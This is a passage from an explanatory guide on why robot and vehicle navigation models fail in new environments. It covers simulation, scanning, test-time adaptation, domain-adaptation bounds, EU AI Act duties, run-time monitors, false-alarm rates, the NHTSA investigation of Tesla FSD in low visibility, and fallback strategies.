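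Simulation avoids most of the labelling because the software already records where everything is, but simulated images look different from real ones. One remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulation at random. Each run has different wall colours, lamps, camera heights and floor friction, so the model can't learn to rely on particular values. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) used this method to train a drone on simulated images alone, and it then flew through real indoor spaces.

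Once somebody has built the simulator, the method mainly requires computing time. It fails when the real site differs in a way that nobody thought to vary in simulation. Very wide variation may also make a robot drive more cautiously than its actual floor requires, because the robot has to cope with many different floors.

Two studies from 2023 suggest that how well a model trained in simulation works in the real world depends heavily on the kind of information it gets from the simulator. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues sent robots to look for household objects in six unfamiliar homes. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into movements, fell from 77% success in simulation to 23% in the homes. A modular system reached 90% in the homes. It first turned the images into a map with labelled objects, then used a network trained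 in simulation to choose where on the map to search. Maps of simulated and real living rooms look much alike, even when the camera images look different.

The second study shows that an end-to-end network can also work in an environment it was not trained in. In *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal*, Truong, Zitkovich and colleagues trained a network only in simulated indoor spaces and ran it outdoors on the four-legged robot Spot. The robot travelled hundreds of metres to its goals without a collision or human help. The network used depth images, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. It also used a rough map, such as a satellite image or a hand-drawn sketch, and failed completely without one. The map supplied information about the route that the robot's sensors did not, and indoor training could not have replaced it.

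The map didn't have to show trees or pedestrians, or show openings in exactly the right place. But in simulation, when noise corrupted half of the map, the network behaved as if it had no map. A buyer considering this method should therefore test it with the worst map that staff are likely to draw.

### Training in a scan of the actual building

A developer can scan the real room instead of simulating thousands of imaginary ones. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) scanned a university classroom, a lounge and two conference rooms with an iPhone 13 Pro Max. They walked around for 20 to 30 minutes per scan and selected 1,000 sharp images with depth readings. They then used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, blurred, coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded ones. After one to two hours of computing, they converted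 the result into a solid 3D model and loaded it into a simulator.

The robot's task was to reach the place shown in a photograph. A network trained on 800 scanned apartments succeeded in 83% of simulated runs in other apartments. These are its results in the university scans before any further training:

| Room | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Conference room A | 85% |
| Conference room B | 88% |
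| Classroom | 53% |
| Lounge | 50% |

The move from apartments to a university made no visible difference in the two small rooms, but success was much lower in the larger ones. A developer could therefore use such scans to find out which rooms the system needs further training for.

After further training in the scans, the real robot's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the network trained on scanned apartments, and 40 points higher than with one trained on artificial homes. This is a large gain for a few hours' work. To succeed, the robot had to stop within 1 m of the goal within 100 steps. Simulated and real success rates were also closely correlated, at 0.87 to 0.97, so the scans are useful for comparing networks before a field trial, although the correlation doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

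Each scan covers only one to three rooms. At two rooms per scan, a building with 60 rooms would need 30 scans, or 10 to 15 hours of walking with the phone, plus the computing and training. The scan also captures the furniture as it stood that day and includes no people walking around. *ReaDy-Go* (2026) addresses the lack of people by adding moving obstacles to scanned scenes.

Chhablani and colleagues also found that a network trained to fit one good scan very closely performed reasonably well in the real room. Such specialisation is hardly a fault in a robot that never leaves one building, but the developer of a robot that serves 200 lobbies would have to keep many specialised networks or check that training in one lobby doesn't reduce performance in the others.

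### Correcting distances during operation

A robot can also correct its model while it drives, provided that it has some measurements it can trust. Chatziparaschis, Georgakis and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement*, do this for distances estimated from a single image. They start with Depth Anything V2, a large model that outputs only relative depth. Its output d at each pixel is related to the true distance D by

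d = s/D + t,

where the scale s and the shift t are unknown.

If the relative depths are right, two measured distances are enough to find the scale s and the shift t. Suppose the output is 5.5 for a point 2 m away and 3.0 for a point 4 m away. Then s = 10 and t = 0.5, and a third point with an output of 1.5 is 10/(1.5 − 0.5) = 10 m away. Ignoring the shift would put it at 6.7 m.

The researchers' system, EM-ViT, leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network during the drive. This network estimates a correction Δ for each pixel and a single number B for the whole image, and the distance is then

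D = f · B / (d + Δ),

where f is the focal length in pixels. The corrections can remove the shift and repair errors in structure, while B sets the scale. The network learns both from scattered lidar points.

The robot's own motion can provide further evidence of distance. If the odometry shows that the camera has moved b metres sideways and a point has shifted by k pixels in the image, the point's distance is f · b/k, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a movement of 10 cm and a shift of 20 pixels, the distance is 4 m. An odometry error of 5% makes the distance wrong by 5%. When the robot drives forwards, points straight ahead hardly shift, so motion is least informative about obstacles directly in its path. In EM-ViT this evidence is optional, and the network uses it by checking whether its estimated distances and the measured movement reproduce an earlier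 image.

Chatziparaschis and colleagues report that the system adapts faster and more accurately than existing depth models on recordings from city driving, a citrus farm and a Mars rover. They also ran it on Spot in an unfamiliar garage. The robot still has to carry a lidar, so the method mainly fills gaps between laser points and doesn't save the cost of the sensor. If the lidar measures the furniture behind a glass wall, the network will learn the wrong distance. Someone walking past can also spoil the comparison with the earlier image.

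### Learning from unlabelled data during use

Some methods adapt a model during use without any trusted measurements. The simplest method changes only how the network scales its internal signals. Many networks convert each signal z to (z − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the signal's average and spread in the training images. In a dim lobby, all the signals may be weaker, so the software recalculates μ and σ from the lobby images.

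*Tent*, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021), goes a step further and adjusts the scaling until the network's answers become more confident. It minimises the entropy

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to answer k. On a standard set of photographs with added noise, blur and artificial weather, the average error was 59.5% without adaptation. Recalculating the averages and spreads reduced it to 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. These are large gains for a method that needs no labels, and the extra computing is modest.

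Confidence can rise even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a path detector gives a platform edge a 60% probability of being safe ground, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.67. Raising the probability to 95% lowers the entropy to 0.20, so the change counts as an improvement under this method, although the robot is now more likely to drive off the platform. Other methods use the model's own confident answers as labels for further training, which can reinforce errors in the same way.

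Robots also provide poor data for such methods. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that adaptation can fail when several kinds of shift occur together, when the software updates on only a few images at a time, or when one class dominates for a while. In the worst case, the model gives the same answer for every image. A robot waiting at a lift for five minutes comes close to the third condition, because it sees thousands of nearly identical views.

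A developer can limit the damage by keeping the original model, restricting how much the new one can differ from it, and testing each update on a small set of labelled images from the site. A safer option is to let the model adapt during installation, test it and then freeze it, so that the customer keeps using the same model that passed the test.

### When adaptation cannot succeed

Ben-David and colleagues also set a limit on how badly a model can do in a new environment. Their result applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the path is clear. Every model h in a family H satisfies

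ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) is the model's error rate in the environment S where it trained, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the new environment T. The middle term, ½ d_HΔH, measures how much the inputs differ between S and T in ways that this family of models can detect. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate in each environment, and ½ d_HΔH is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single model in the family can achieve.

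Unlabelled data can help estimate the middle term, because disagreements can be counted without knowing the right answers. If the error rate on the street is 2%, the middle term is 15 points and λ is 3 points, the error rate in the station is at most 20%. If adaptation reduces the middle term to 5 points and leaves the others unchanged, the limit falls to 10%. For large networks, the bound is usually too loose to give a useful figure for a real product.

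The definition of λ is more useful for recognising hopeless cases. Since no model can have a lower sum of error rates than λ, every model also satisfies

ε_T(h) ≥ λ − ε_S(h).

Suppose software has to decide whether to trust a satellite position using only the phone's uncertainty radius. In both environments, 30% of positions have a radius of 5 m, but these are all accurate on the street and all wrong beside the station. Any rule must treat these positions the same way in both places, so its two error rates add up to at least 30%, and λ is therefore at least 30%. A rule with an error rate of 2% on the street must be wrong at least 28% of the time beside the station, however much unlabelled data it processes.

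A separate rule for the station would avoid this limit, but the developer would need correct positions from the station to learn it. Adding an input, such as a survey that marks the bad zone, also works because it lets the system treat that zone differently. If the sensor readings are identical at two platforms, even a separate rule can't distinguish them.

Making the two environments look alike to the model can also cause errors. In the earlier example, a person was in the walker's path in 5% of pavement images and 50% of concourse images. If adaptation makes the network's internal signals follow exactly the same distribution in both places, the detector will give alarms for the same share of images in both. If that share is 5%, it will miss a person in at least 45% of concourse images. If it is 50%, it will give false alarms for at least 45% of pavement images. For any share in between,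 the two error rates will still add up to at least 45 percentage points. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version of this result. A developer who uses such a method should therefore check that each correct answer is about equally common in both places.

### Restricting places, speed and conditions

If no remedy works or is worthwhile, the buyer can restrict where the system is used. For the invented walking guide that fails on 2% of outdoor runs and 20% of indoor runs, restricting it to outdoor use would reduce the customer's overall failure rate from 12.8% to 2%. But it would also exclude the 60% of walks that are indoors, so a blind traveller could not use the guide inside a station. The buyer should report the share of excluded walks together with the lower failure rate, because excluding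 enough walks can produce almost any success rate.

A narrower restriction may be enough. If the delivery robot fails because its camera adapts too slowly as it crosses a 3 m entrance, slowing from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s there gives the camera three more seconds to adapt and adds only that much time to each delivery. A lower speed also shortens the stopping distance. Other options are to use the robot only at certain hours or to require an attendant at difficult entrances.

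Restrictions based on a map fail when the place changes. In October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, in quick succession. FLYING gives the first flight's planned altitude as about 200 feet, while the boom could reach about 300 feet. A map of permanent buildings wouldn't have included the crane.

Small obstacles are also difficult to exclude. That November, another MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's garden. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* describes a later case in which a drone hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. Amazon could refuse to deliver to gardens with overhead cables, but someone would have to inspect every garden, and its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day.

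The restriction also needs reliable enforcement. Software that stops a guide robot from operating inside a station may depend on satellite positioning, which is often poor at the station's boundary. A locked door, a physical barrier or a member of staff who switches the robot on can be more dependable than this software.

### What EU law requires suppliers to state

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to document many of these limits. Three of its articles matter most here:

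| Article | Duty of the supplier | Question for a buyer to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10(4) | Use data that take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires | Do the training and test data include buildings like ours? |
| 13 | State in the instructions the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or create risks | Which light, surfaces, weather and crowds cause trouble? |
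| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy and how it was measured | What counted as a failure, and where did the tests take place? |

Article 13 also requires results for particular groups "when appropriate", but only for people on whom the supplier intends the system to be used. That should cover blind users of a walking guide. It less clearly covers a child whom a delivery robot passes on the pavement, so a buyer should ask for those results separately.

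Article 15 mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. For systems that continue to learn in use, it requires suppliers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. But it sets no numerical limits, and a supplier could meet the duty to declare accuracy by declaring a low figure.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which is the more likely category for a robot.

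Many navigation systems may fall outside these articles. Sector laws, rather than the Act, largely govern cars and drones, and an ordinary phone app for walking isn't high-risk merely because people rely on it. A buyer should ask the supplier for the system's classification in writing. Whatever the classification, the purchase contract can require the information specified in these articles now, along with new test results after every software update.

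## Detecting unsuitable conditions during operation

Restricting a system to good light or dry weather is of little use if it keeps operating when fog comes in. A run-time monitor is a component that assesses whether the system's outputs are still reliable during operation. If the monitor raises an alarm, the system can slow down, stop or call a person.

The most direct monitor compares measured values with the written operating conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and tilt are within the limits for a normal approach. When they applied the same limits to an existing set of 12,212 training images, only about 64% passed.

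Such a check is easy to explain and verify, but it covers only conditions that someone has listed and a sensor measures. Dario and colleagues also added blur, fog and noise to their test images. The position data stayed the same, so this monitor could not detect that the images were degraded.

### Signal quality and disagreement between sensors

Other simple monitors track the strength of the raw measurements, such as satellite signal strength or the number of matched points in a camera image. The eigenvalue test for lidar is another example. These checks take little computation and are good at finding a blocked or broken sensor, but they miss measurements that are strong but wrong. A satellite signal reflected by a metal-coated façade can be almost as strong as a direct one. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, the images were fine but their timestamps were wrong.

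Comparing two sources of information can reveal some of these errors. A navigation filter predicts the next position from the last one and the motion sensors, then corrects it with each new measurement. Engineers call the difference between the measurement z and the prediction ẑ the innovation:

ν = z − ẑ.

The filter also keeps an estimate P of the prediction's uncertainty and an estimate R of the measurement's. The innovation test calculates

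d² = νᵀ (P + R)⁻¹ ν

and rejects the measurement if d² is too large. For a position on a flat map, d² exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time if P and R are right and the errors follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the standard deviation in each direction is 3 m for the prediction and 4 m for a satellite position. The combined variance is 9 + 16 = 25 m². If the satellite position is 10 m from the prediction, d² = 100/25 = 4 and the filter accepts it. At 20 m, d² = 400/25 = 16 and the filter rejects it.

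The test can miss an error that grows slowly. With these uncertainties, the filter moves its estimate 9/25, or 36%, of the way towards each satellite position it accepts. If a walker stands still while the satellite position drifts by 1 m per update, the estimate follows the drift and is about 28 m off after 30 updates, although d² never exceeds 0.31.

The test also depends on the filter's estimate of its uncertainty. After a long tunnel, the prediction's standard deviation may have grown to 30 m, and the satellite position 20 m away would then give a d² of only 0.44. A rejection doesn't show which source is wrong. If the user entered the wrong starting point, the filter may keep rejecting correct satellite positions.

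Developers can also compare the outputs of several trained models. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle monitor that detected inconsistencies between perception models. The evaluation was only qualitative, and it didn't test the automatic switch to a backup driving mode. This kind of monitor can't detect an error that all the models make, such as missing the same car in fog.

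### Image quality

Dario and colleagues check each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) before the runway detector processes it. They fit a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and choose cut-offs for extreme values, for instance the most extreme 1%. An image triggers an alarm if any of the four properties falls beyond its cut-offs.

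If the check on each of the four properties wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, and these errors are independent, the monitor wrongly flags 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of them. Checking more properties catches more kinds of bad image but also raises the false alarm rate.

Checks based on properties of the whole image, such as average brightness, can miss a small patch of glare. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 30 pixels wide at 60 m. Glare covering 40 by 40 pixels can hide the car, but it fills less than 0.1% of a two-megapixel image and hardly changes the average brightness. Calculating the properties separately for the part of the image that shows the road ahead would make such glare easier to detect.

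### Scores of unfamiliarity

A more general approach measures how unlike the training data an input is. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is a list of numbers from inside the network that describes the image, μ is the average of those lists over the training data and Σ describes how they vary. The formula is the same as in the innovation test, with the training average in place of the prediction. Another score is the distance to the nearest training examples.

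These scores measure how unfamiliar an input is, which is a poor proxy for whether the model will get it wrong. A model may handle a strange image well, and it may confidently miss a half-hidden person on an ordinary street.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured how much this matters for a person detector. Each monitor rejected images it rated as risky, and the researchers calculated the share of people the detector found in the remaining images. They set the alarm threshold to give 5% false alarms on ordinary photographs. KNN, ViM and GRAM score how unfamiliar an image is, while KGFP is the researchers' own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's successes and misses.

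| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of six unusual kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the three unfamiliarity scores were almost useless. Given one image with a missed person and one without, the best of the three rated the image with the miss as riskier only 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. KGFP did so 92.9% of the time. The comparison favours KGFP because only KGFP was trained on labelled misses, but it is still strong evidence that a developer who wants to catch misses should train the monitor on them.

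KGFP is much weaker outside its training conditions. The paper's table gives 34.2% for novel kinds of image, which also include cartoons, sketches and tattoos, although its conclusion claims about 85% for both ordinary and novel kinds. The bad-weather figure, which is more relevant to a vehicle, is 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in images the monitor had accepted. KGFP also has to run a second large network on every image, which may be too slow for a small robot.

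### Tests on robots and a vessel

Monitors can do better when the robot's normal behaviour is very regular. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) tested a monitor on data from a mobile robot and an autonomous vessel. The monitor forecasts the system's next states and raises an alarm if the actual states look abnormal. With the threshold set to catch 95% of abnormal cases, it passed 94% of normal cases for the robot and 96% for the vessel. The monitor doesn't yet use cameras or lidar, so these results are little evidence of how well it would detect glare or fog.

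Predicting whether a robot will fail at its task is harder. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) evaluated failure monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. In the main comparison on robot arms, five measures of unfamiliarity scored only 0.54 to 0.70. In a real kitchen, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.78 on tasks the monitor had seen before and 0.63 on new ones.

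Some of these monitors also raise the alarm too soon. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that existing methods based on unfamiliarity tend to flag runs as failures early on. A monitor that raises the alarm at the start of every run would score well on warning time alone, because it always gives the longest possible warning. *ReAP* (2026) therefore combines warning time with balanced accuracy, on which such a monitor would score only 0.5.

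The alarm threshold usually comes from runs that went well. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores in such runs, for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The study used 50 normal runs for each simulated task but only ten for the real robot. With ten runs, the 95th percentile is close to the highest score, which a new normal run exceeds about one time in 11. If all ten runs took place on a sunny afternoon, the false-alarm rate on an overcast morning could be far higher.

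### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to good conditions, which are much more common than bad ones. Suppose visibility is bad 1% of the time and a monitor catches 90% of it. In 10,000 checks:

- 100 take place in bad visibility, and the monitor gives 90 correct alarms
- 9,900 take place in good visibility, and it gives 495 false ones

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half of all alarms to be correct. If 1% of its cases were abnormal, the monitor for the mobile robot above would do no better, with about 14% of its alarms correct.

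The same monitor's alarms are right much more often in a place with more bad weather. If visibility is bad 10% of the time, two thirds of its alarms are right. A supplier who tests on equal numbers of clear and foggy recordings would find 95% are right. Buyers should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per hour of normal use, which they can compare with their own needs. At one check a minute, a 5% false alarm rate means about three an hour.

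Requiring several alarms in a row removes many false ones. If the checks were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur only 0.0125% of the time in good visibility, and the monitor would catch 73% of the bad cases from the first three checks. But successive images are very similar, so a patch of odd light that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two. Waiting for more alarms also delays detection.

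### How much time a warning leaves

At 25 m/s (90 km/h) with 60 m of visibility, a car reaches an obstacle 60/25 = 2.4 seconds after it comes into view. Suppose the monitor takes 0.5 seconds to raise the alarm, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The car then needs

25 × 2 + 25² / (2 × 7) = 95 m

to stop. It has only 10 m left when the driver starts to brake, and hits a stationary obstacle at about 22 m/s. To stop within 60 m, the car would have to be travelling at no more than 18 m/s, or about 65 km/h, when the obstacle appears.

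If the car brakes by itself after the same half second, it stops in 57 m, which is barely short enough. On a wet road, it wouldn't stop in time. The alternative is to give the alarm before an obstacle appears. If the camera can detect a fog bank from 200 m away, the car has eight seconds before entering it, which is enough time to slow down.

Monitors that add up evidence over time face this limit directly. A standard method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) updates a total

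S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(g(x_t) / f(x_t)))

with each measurement x_t, where f is its probability in normal conditions and g its probability after the change. It gives the alarm when the total passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that the average delay grew from 8.2 to 12.4 steps when the kind of change was unknown. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 25 m/s would cover 31 m in 12.4 steps, more than half of the 60 m.

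### The US investigation of Tesla's low-visibility alerts

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is conducting a large investigation into late warnings from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began to remove radar from the system and rely on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced software to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

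NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. In one, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

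*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage of its investigation, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes in similar environments. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

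The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

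The crash count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA suspects under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes before the system switches off. The agency also asks for counts of correct and false alarms, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". That document isn't public, so the title alone is weak evidence.

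According to the letter, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency asks why. Drivers tire of false alarms, so a quieter alert could be sensible, but someone who has to react within two seconds may not notice a silent yellow message.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the probe as under way in October 2026, and there was no public sign of a recall or of Tesla's answers. An open investigation isn't a finding of defect. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles also can't show whether FSD is more dangerous in fog than a human driver, because nobody has published how far each drives in fog. The letter's questions cover total mileage in each driving mode, but not mileage in fog.

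### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave for switching off the radar. He said the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He also said that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution.

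Radar can return strong echoes from bridges and metal signs, and software that relies on them may brake when the road is clear. Radar also can't detect the color of a traffic light or painted lane lines. When two sensors disagree, the software still needs a rule for choosing between them.

Human drivers also crash in fog, but careful ones avoid it by slowing down when they can't see. A camera-only car could do the same, but only if it reliably detects that its view is poor. Without radar, it has to detect this with the same cameras it drives by, which makes the visibility monitor much more important. Fog and dust interfere little with radar, as Jalopnik points out. Jalopnik says the same of lidar, but this overstates lidar's reliability, because dense fog also scatters laser light.

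Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The agency has asked for the test results. Even if the method works as described, it can't reveal a car behind thick dust, because hardly any light from that car reaches the camera.

### Slowing, stopping, rerouting and handing over

The best response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are false. Suppose a delivery robot has three false alarms an hour. If it slows from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s for 20 seconds each time, it loses 30 seconds an hour. If it stops and waits two minutes for a remote operator, it loses six minutes. Slowing down is therefore a good first response to a doubtful alarm, and the robot can stop if the signs get worse.

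| Fallback | Useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The system still sees a short distance | Faster traffic may hit it from behind |
| Stop | The system is slow and out of the way | It may block a road or an exit |
| Choose another route | The map shows where tracking works well | There may be no other route |
| Hand over to a person | The person is alert and has time | Attention fades while the system works well |

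Stopping can be dangerous in the conditions that cause the alarm. A driver travelling at 25 m/s needs 82 m to stop, even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, so on a motorway with 60 m of visibility they could hit a car that has stopped in its lane. A level crossing or the middle of a pedestrian crossing is also a bad place to stop. Driverless cars that stop in the wrong place can delay fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US transport department has urged developers to fix such interference. A drone can't hover if it has lost the camera tracking it needs to hold its position.

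Moving to a safer place first is usually better, but it requires some of the perception that has just become unreliable. The developer can mark lay-bys and other safe stopping places on the map in advance, and the system can keep track of how to reach the nearest one while its perception still works.

A robot can also avoid places where it is likely to get lost. TranSpread's *Smarter navigation* (2025) describes how researchers at Cardiff University and Hohai University trained a simulated robot to do this. The robot divides its surroundings into 24 directions and counts the points it uses for camera tracking in each. Training rewarded movements that kept its position estimate accurate, so the robot learned to prefer directions with many of these points.

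The robot reached its goal in 49% of difficult indoor runs, compared with 33% for conventional navigation with SLAM. It took longer routes but got lost less often. The improvement is useful because it removes about a quarter of the failures, but the robot still failed in about half of its runs. These results come from a press release, and the researchers haven't yet tested the method on a real robot or among pedestrians.

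Handing control to a person works worst when the system is usually reliable, because people stop paying attention. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far shows that poor visibility played a part. If the driver's account is right, he would not have seen a visual warning in time.

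A remote operator may be more alert but sees the road through the same sun-dazzled camera, and so needs another source of information, such as a second camera facing away from the sun. A blind person using a walking guide can still check the ground with a cane. If the guide loses its position, it should say so plainly and stop giving directions, but it shouldn't tell the person to stand still in the middle of a road.

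Buyers should test the monitor and the fallback together, on a closed site. A tester can slide a translucent film in front of the camera while the robot approaches a soft dummy, and record when the view becomes too poor, when the alarm sounds and where the robot stops. If a person supervises the robot, the test should come after an hour of uneventful driving, because a bored supervisor will react much more slowly than one who has just heard the instructions.
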